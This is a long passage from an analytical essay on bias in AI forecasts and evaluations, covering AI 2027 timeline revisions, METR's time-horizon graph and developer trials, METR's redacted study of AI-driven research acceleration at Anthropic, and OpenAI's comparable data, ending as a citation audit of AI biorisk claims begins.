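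*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a narrower outside check by Epoch AI, compared forecasts from a wider group with what happened. People who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. These views don't have to go together, since a forecaster can expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that benchmarks mean much. Epoch AI cites such doubt as a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize.

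In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AI development was several months ahead of AI 2027, citing METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure. In a fairer assessment, someone with no stake in the result would grade every prediction in the April 2025 text.

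### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives each forecaster's past median arrival dates for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
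| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Their dates then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers a slightly different milestone, the "automated coder", a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The team's dates moved slightly earlier again in August. By November, according to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo was saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

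Several newspapers compared different statistics when they presented the January 2026 dates as a retreat from 2027. For the team, 2027 had been the mode, the single most likely year, and the medians were later because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was still writing, and he has said they kept the original year because rewriting the scenario would have taken a lot of time.

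The title gives an earlier year than the team's median forecasts, and this is the closest the case comes to strategic framing. The team stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario, but admits it did not report its medians very prominently, and it did not add a paragraph explaining the difference until November 2025. Many readers probably took the title as the team's central forecast. However, the team published the medians alongside the scenario, which suggests it was not trying to hide them.

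Lifland's longer record of forecasts is harder to explain with a simple theory of bias. In 2021, his median was 2060, partly because he assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates or selected for expecting them. His next five medians were 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. By his own later standards, he had apparently allowed too much for other people's bias. He recalls that he moved to 2035 at least partly because he was spending time around people with earlier dates. He may have learned something from them, or he may simply have drifted towards their views.

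### A test for revisions

Five successive changes in the same direction look suspicious because an honest forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects new evidence to raise her probability, she should raise it now.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test from this principle. It measures a forecaster's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), where p is her probability. Her uncertainty is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and zero when she is certain. For an honest forecaster, the expected sum of the squared changes in p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p).

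Suppose a forecaster is at 30 per cent and tomorrow's news will move her to either 50 or 10 per cent, with equal chances. Either way she moves by 0.2, so the squared change is 0.04. Her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) where p is her current probability, is 0.21 today. Tomorrow it will be either 0.25 or 0.09, which average 0.17, so the expected fall is also 0.04. If her next probability, q, equals p on average, the two always match because both equal the average of q² minus p².

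A hypothetical forecaster puts the probability that a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2027 at 40 per cent, then 70, 30, 65 and 25, and finally 0 when the date passes without one. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.16, 0.1225, 0.16 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.595. Her uncertainty fell by only 0.24, from 0.4 × 0.6 to zero. She moved about two and a half times as much as she should have expected to, which suggests that she overreacted to news. Too little movement would suggest that she clung to her opinion.

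A single series can mislead, however. Suppose another forecaster also starts at 40 per cent and thinks the system is equally likely to arrive in each of the next eight quarters. If she learns only that it hasn't arrived yet, her forecasts should be roughly 40, 37, 33, 29, 25, 20, 14, 8 and 0 per cent, and the squared changes add up to only about 0.02. She looks stubborn, but her updates are correct. If the system had arrived, her probability would have jumped to 100 per cent, and the squared changes would have added up to about 0.57 on average. Weighting the two outcomes by her original 60 and 40 per cent gives 0.24, which matches the formula. The test therefore needs many questions, including some where the event happens.

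The test can't yet be applied to the AI 2027 forecasts, because it requires probabilities for a fixed date and the longest published record consists of medians. Medians can drift predictably even when a forecaster is honest. Someone who always gives the system a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the coming year has a median about six and a half years away, so her median date moves a year later for every year in which the system doesn't arrive. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years during 2025, and this kind of drift could explain about one of them.

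The team has also changed what it is forecasting. The automated coder is a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. Since August 2026, the team has also assumed in its forecasts that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its earlier documents implied that it was allowing for such slowdowns, though some members had assumed there would be none. A forecast can move earlier under the new condition even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology. The fall from 55 to 30 per cent is for a fixed date, but the two figures are a program's outputs before and after repairs, and Lifland's own beliefs differed from both.

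The team could fix most of this by keeping one definition and one set of conditions, and by giving at each update the probabilities that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035. These three forecasts would still be closely related, so a fair test would need similar series on other subjects. Until then, Lifland's run of five earlier dates is only weak evidence of slow updating, because a single lasting surprise about language models could have produced all five.

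## METR's time-horizon graph and its trial with software developers

The simpler of the AI 2027 timing models extended a trend that METR had measured, so any bias in METR's measurement would carry over into the forecast. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's graph of the trend has also encouraged calls to slow AI development, from people including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Four months after releasing the graph, METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. That result suits people who doubt that AI is progressing rapidly, whereas the graph suits those who expect it to. Comparing how METR handled the two is a limited test of whether it treats welcome and unwelcome results alike.

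### How METR builds the graph

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks for the original version of the graph. The shortest 66, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, take about eight hours each.

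METR paid skilled programmers and engineers to attempt the longer tasks, and its own staff timed the shortest ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times.

For each AI model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability of success, p, on a task of length t:

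p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is 50 per cent, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The other number, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, which is roughly typical, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually works much faster.

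The graph plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Who supplied the human times

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His most serious complaint is about how METR measured the time people take to complete the tasks. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, paid them by the hour, and ended up with about three successful timings per task.

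People from METR's networks are certainly unrepresentative, but it is hard to tell which way this biases the result. Most had attended leading universities. If they were faster than ordinary programmers, METR rated its tasks as too short and understated what AI could do. But they were also new to the code, which would have slowed them down. On a few real jobs from one of METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A one-hour horizon might therefore mean only 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the code.

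Each task's estimated length is imprecise because it is based on few timings. METR later estimated that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length. If the errors are independent, the average of three timings should usually be within a factor of two. An error of that size matters little to a trend that runs from seconds to hours, but averaging cannot remove an error shared by everyone METR hired.

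Hourly pay rewards slowness, as Witkin says, but he also reports bonuses for success and speed. Someone on $100 an hour, attempting a task that took people two hours on average, would earn an extra $100 for succeeding and another $200 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn them $100 but might lose them the $200. Kwa and colleagues thought their payments encouraged people to guess, or to give up early and move on to another task. They also discarded failed attempts, which probably made the longer tasks look shorter than they were.

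*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises a concern about a different incentive. The contributor, who designed tasks for METR, recalls that both they and the tester they recruited earned more if the tester reported a longer time. The contributor then repeated METR's analysis using only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The result hardly changed, and the long-run trend still pointed to AI completing month-long tasks in 2030.

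If METR had overestimated every task's length tenfold, the trend line would move down but keep its slope. AI would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, a delay of about 1.9 years. An error that grew with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope. This is a realistic worry because METR has no human timings for most of its longer tasks.

### Caveats and revisions

In January 2026, METR responded to critics in general in a note by Thomas Kwa that does not name Witkin (METR, 2026). Kwa wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On tasks that involve using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa still defended the slope of the long-run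 trend, which he considered more important than any single model's horizon.

Other critics had focused on this imprecision. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons grew during 2025. A friendlier critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models whose abilities clearly differ.

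METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, slightly faster than it had previously estimated, and every 89 days since 2024. Newer AI models, rather than the new tasks, may account for some of the difference from the original figure.

The next revision, in March, instead lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR (2026) explained that it had fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, which had made strong models look better and weak ones worse and so exaggerated the pace of improvement. The effect on the trend was modest, because a fall of 20 per cent is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress at the rates METR had measured.

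The same post shows that a model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those surprising failures let the fitted curve drop more steeply, so it crossed the 50 per cent line at a shorter task length.

METR now says that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, applies this limit and leaves out models with longer horizons when it fits the trend. Nguyen and Fithian date the last point on the graph, for Claude Mythos, to May 2026. The graph therefore can't show whether progress has sped up since then.

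Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models drops the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two steps look the same on the graph. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

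### The trial with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI. When it was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

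The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 per cent. Economists predicted 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38. But tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so it narrowly excluded zero. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including how well the developers knew their projects and how large those projects were. They said AI might still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

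Most of Witkin's complaints about the graph also apply to the trial. METR recruited only 16 developers, some through its professional networks, and paid them $150 an hour for work they timed themselves. The hourly pay probably biases the result little, because it applied equally to work with and without AI, just as a constant error in task lengths leaves the graph's doubling time unchanged. But anyone who cites either study and dismisses the other because so few people took part is applying a double standard, whether they are a sceptic or an enthusiast.

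The two results can also both be right. The graph compares AI with contractors who had never seen the code, whereas the trial tested whether AI could help people who knew the code very well. An AI model that can do an hour of a newcomer's work might save an expert only a few minutes, which could be less than the time it takes to write instructions and check the output.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February. With AI, the returning developers' tasks took 18 per cent less time (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers' tasks took 4 per cent less time (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long the tasks took.

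METR described its data as unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had left some tasks out of the trial so that they wouldn't have to do them without it. One developer left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. If the missing developers and tasks were those that AI helped most, the trial understated the benefit. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

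An organisation that wanted to find rapid progress could use this argument to explain away a small effect. The argument is plausible, but developers withheld tasks because they believed AI would save time on them, and in the first trial that belief was wrong on average. AI may therefore save less time on the missing tasks than METR supposes.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives speedups of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the assumptions about tasks and developers, compared with 6 per cent overall. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large speedups, to see how much the missing work could matter. The 19 per cent slowdown is therefore a finding about early-2025 tools, and quoting it as the effect of current tools leaves out the later evidence.

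### Other possible headlines

One sign of filtering is a headline result that depends on an arbitrary choice of measure. A reader can check for this by listing the defensible measures, ideally before seeing any results, then recalculating the conclusion under each and comparing the published version with the others.

Kwa and colleagues' main forecast was that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend held and applied to real work. They counted a month as 167 working hours, which is 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, this would take 3.7 years. The table repeats the calculation with other measures. In the second row, o3's 80 per cent horizon is assumed to be a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, in line with the paper's findings.

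| Measure | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Years after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, all tasks, 2019–2025 (the headline) | 207 days | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 80% success | 204 days | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% success, 2023–2025 models, without the shortest tasks | 172 days | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| 50% success, every task a tenth as long | 207 days | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Trend from SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software fixes | About 70 days | 6.5 | 1.2 |

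The published measure falls in the middle. The claim "within five years" holds in four of the five rows and narrowly fails in the other. METR could have used the 70-day doubling time for the most alarming headline, but it warned that this figure was probably too short because the people who estimated the task lengths had underestimated the easiest ones.

METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource, that make real work harder than a test. No model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half, and Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating this, rather than the time-horizon graph, as the main result. He is right that METR gave it less prominence. METR mentions in the paper's introduction that AI does much worse on messy tasks, but not in the abstract, and most of the detail is in an appendix.

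Using messy tasks for the headline result would have made AI look less capable but would not have removed the trend. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and tidier halves of the set. The messier tasks also tended to be longer, which explains part of the low success rate on them. But no task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and METR thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9, so the steady improvement might not extend to work that messy.

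METR's figures for the newest models do less well on this test than its trend does. In its March post, METR tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent. Leaving out tasks that METR had made public lowered the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR wrote that most reasonable alternatives reduce recent 50 per cent horizons, so its published figures are towards the high end. But the other curves raised 80 per cent horizons, to as much as double, so a preference for impressive numbers would not explain the choice of curve very well.

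The analyses of the developer trial all show that AI slowed developers down, but by different amounts. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34 per cent. METR had a good reason to publish the smaller figure of 19 per cent, which accounts for the tasks done with AI happening to be slightly harder. Developers who used similar editing software with and without AI were slowed by 24 per cent. All these figures come from the same 16 people, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that another group would also have been slowed down.

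### Publishing unwelcome results

An organisation that filters its results might also give less prominence to those its authors did not expect. Becker and colleagues call the slowdown surprising but report it in the abstract and the opening graph, as Kwa and colleagues did with the rising time horizon. METR's *Notes*, a list of its less polished research, also includes findings that suit each side. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In July, Kwa argued that AI had plausibly more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers.

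Prominence also depends on how many warnings accompany a result. METR (2025) published notes in August on how it had communicated the slowdown. It tries to prevent predictable misreadings "without distorting results to fit our own particular worldview", and calls this a tricky balance. The aim is reasonable, but a biased researcher could put more effort into preventing the misreadings she disliked. METR's notes appeared within about a month of the slowdown result, while Kwa's list of misreadings of the graph appeared nine months after the graph. The original paper on the graph already discussed its limitations at length, so the delay is weak evidence of unequal treatment.

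Publishing one unwelcome result shows that METR doesn't suppress them all, but little else. Suppose a biased organisation would publish half of its unwelcome results and an unbiased one all of them. If METR had only one such result, publishing it would double the odds that METR was unbiased. If it had several and outsiders saw only one, the odds would rise by less or even fall. Outsiders don't know how many studies METR abandoned, or what it left out of its work inside companies such as Anthropic.

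The slowdown was also surprising enough to bring METR attention, so publishing it may not have been a sacrifice. A dull result that undermined the time-horizon graph would be a harder test for bias. The March correction comes closer to such a result, since it lowered the graph's most impressive figures and METR announced it without any striking new finding.

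## METR's investigation of Anthropic and the evidence withheld

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study estimating how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and many readers shortened their timelines in response. Outsiders rarely learn how much an investigator has left out, but METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

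### Eleven weeks inside the company

Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what they could examine, which included unreleased models' benchmark scores, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, counts of the code staff had written, and internal surveys. The researchers also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

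METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it allows for flaws in the index as well as noise in the scores.

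According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and stressed that the share was very uncertain. If the doubling took Anthropic's pace from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration.

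METR warned that Anthropic's progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If the company's normal pace was a quarter higher than METR measured, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. METR also noted that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. It also gave reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, such as signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

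The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot test. Anthropic had already reported 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

### What Anthropic removed

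METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. The agreement also let METR publish its general conclusions about risk, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the public version.

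METR included a table of the main evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that the table, or explanations elsewhere in the text, covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to withhold.

Anthropic also redacted most of METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is also among the report's most alarming, so readers had particular reason to want the full analysis.

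Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

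These reasons are plausible, but a company that preferred not to be checked would give the same ones. If anything, they are weak evidence that the speedup is real. A company that had found no way to speed up its research would have fewer secrets to protect, but it would still have some, because competitors would also like to know which methods failed.

Milgrom's rule is hard to apply here, because a customer can assume the worst about missing facts only if she knows what the salesman wants her to believe. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and rapid progress might attract investors. It also publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk, and slower progress would support that argument. An investor following the rule would assume that the missing evidence pointed to slower progress, while a regulator would assume that it pointed to faster progress.

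METR saw the evidence unredacted, so the redactions cannot have misled it. But its view was still incomplete, because Anthropic declined in a few cases to provide relevant information that was too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data, carried out analysis and commented on the work. Even a reader who trusts METR completely is therefore relying partly on Anthropic's choices.

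When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models, it found that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. In November 2026, however, it warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Both camps see the lack of evidence as a problem. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thought the report was "missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who said the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

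McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". It had apparently not done so by late November, when the technology writer Ramez Naam complained in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic had yet to release data as detailed as OpenAI's.

### Did METR expect to find acceleration?

Readers would have more reason to doubt METR's reading of ambiguous evidence if its researchers had wanted or expected a dramatic result. Zvi says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. One reason for such caution, given in METR's report, is that research usually becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a large acceleration would require much more of some other input.

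However, at least one METR researcher already thought the effect was large. Kwa (2026) based his July estimate of a more than twofold gain on Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He labelled the estimate his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed. Their disagreement supports Zvi's account of the team, but the evidence would be stronger if METR had recorded each researcher's estimate before the work began in August.

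METR's treatment of staff surveys is a better test, because it has reviewed surveys that supported opposite conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, and cited a survey of staff who used the model. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. It said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

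By October, the survey evidence pointed to danger instead. Anthropic employees using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR called these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as a whole company's. METR had also advised caution about its own survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times.

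METR therefore discounted a reassuring survey and an alarming one for similar reasons, as an unbiased investigator should. It was slightly more generous to the alarming one, listing among its findings that interviews and surveys were "consistent with" AI doubling the pace of progress. But if a reported 12-fold gain is consistent with a doubling, it is also consistent with much smaller and larger effects.

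### Who METR depends on

METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. It needs their cooperation because no law requires Anthropic to admit METR's researchers the way a bank must admit its examiners. A company might not invite back an evaluator that criticised it too harshly.

Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors during the project, and the co-author declined. METR disclosed this and said that its new rules would require anyone in that position to withdraw. None of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledged in May that some had "strong social ties" to people who worked at AI companies. The declined offer is weak evidence of bias. It might have made the co-author more sympathetic to Anthropic while they were considering it, but one person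 could not easily have changed a conclusion the team had argued over.

METR's funding could bias it towards alarm. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of its successors. A finding that little of this was happening would have made the work look less urgent. METR's need for access could also bias it towards whichever answer Anthropic preferred. We cannot assume that the two biases cancel out, especially when it is unclear which answer that was.

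The May review is the best evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. METR found that Anthropic had not justified its claim of low risk, a finding Anthropic had little to gain from. METR published an updated review alongside the original but recommended the original, which assessed Anthropic's report as METR had first received it. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access three months later, so in this instance at least, METR did not lose access by criticising the company.

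METR criticised Anthropic again on the day it published its main report. It had also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had said in the August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

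That statement is consistent with METR's figures, which imply an AI speedup of about 1.7 times. METR's criticism must therefore rest on more than a comparison of the two published figures, and outsiders cannot fully check it. It is also weaker evidence of independence than the May review, because a company about to sell shares might not mind a finding that it was progressing faster than it had admitted.

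### OpenAI's smaller effect

On 18 November, OpenAI published more detailed data about its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

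These figures could overstate how much the agents improved. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People still supplied most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models.

OpenAI also measured how quickly its models were improving, using an internal version of the same index that Anthropic had adapted. The rate was 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is only 17 per cent higher than Epoch AI's estimate.

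| | METR's study of Anthropic | OpenAI's study of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Recent period | Since October 2025 | Since August 2025 |
| Compared with | Anthropic's own earlier pace | Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024 |
| Recent pace divided by comparison pace | 1.9 | 1.17 |
| Who decided what to publish | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | OpenAI |

The gap between the two ratios exaggerates the difference between the companies. OpenAI's comparison period overlaps with its recent one, so any acceleration raises the average pace in both. Suppose half of Epoch AI's period fell after August 2025, and the leading models improved by 16.4 points a year during that half. For the average to be 14, they must have improved by 11.6 points a year in the earlier half, so the new pace would be about 1.4 times the old. This is still below METR's estimate for Anthropic, though slightly above the 1.3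 that METR said would not surprise it.

The two companies may also really differ, since Anthropic may have started from a slower pace or found better ways to use AI in its research. OpenAI's study was more open about its data, but OpenAI alone chose which data to release and how to interpret them. METR's study had an independent judge but relied on withheld evidence. Open data and independent judgment don't fully replace each other, so OpenAI's smaller figure does not refute METR's.

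### Withholding, omission and selection

Evidence can be lost when the company under study withholds it, the investigator omits it, or a reader quotes selectively. A disclosure table like the one in METR's report works best against withholding by the company, since it can show which conclusions depend on hidden evidence and what kind of evidence it was. Readers still can't tell from the table whether the investigator interpreted that evidence correctly, and the table can list evidence the company refused to show the investigator only if the investigator knows that evidence exists.

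A table would be more useful if it also recorded whether each hidden item pointed to faster or slower progress than the published estimate. Without this, readers tend to guess. Zvi, for example, takes METR to imply that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

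Omissions by the investigator are harder to detect, because the investigator also compiles the table. METR faced this problem in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims.

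METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers can't judge the effect of the omissions without knowing how many claims were left out, how serious they were and which companies they concerned. If most concerned one company, that company would look safer than the other three. Even if METR could not repeat the claims, it could publish a table showing how many were omitted for each company and the reason for each omission.

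Fixing the questions in advance also makes omissions easier to notice. In October 2026, METR published a list of questions about the acceleration of AI research that it thought the public needed answered. It organised its conclusions about Anthropic around these questions the following month, so readers can check whether any went unanswered. This is only a partial safeguard, because METR's researchers had been looking at Anthropic's data since August and could have known which questions would have interesting answers.

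A disclosure table makes selective quotation easier to spot, though it cannot prevent it. A worried writer can still quote "twice as fast" without the range of 1.3 to 3, and a sceptic can quote OpenAI's 17 per cent without mentioning the overlapping periods. Anyone with the full list of findings can see what each writer left out, but cannot tell from it why they did so.

Sometimes people leave out evidence because a company has withheld it. Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, relying on internal data from OpenAI and Google. He says he uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released enough of it. His explanation is candid and his choice is reasonable, but his evidence therefore largely excludes the company where METR found that progress had doubled.

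## Claims about AI and biological weapons

A footnote in a policy paper can also make a claim look better supported than it is. A citation audit checks for this. The auditor lists the sources given for a claim, reads each one, notes what was measured, and follows the citations until reaching an observation or a dead end.

In late 2023, 1a3orn, a blogger on the forum LessWrong, checked the claim that open AI models would help bioterrorists. Anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and remove its safeguards. *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) started from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and followed every citation about biological risk.

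### Following the footnotes

The audit assessed each source on two questions: whether AI gave people information they couldn't easily get from the internet or a textbook, and whether a lack of information is what stops would-be attackers. If equipment and practical skill are the main obstacles, better information makes little difference.

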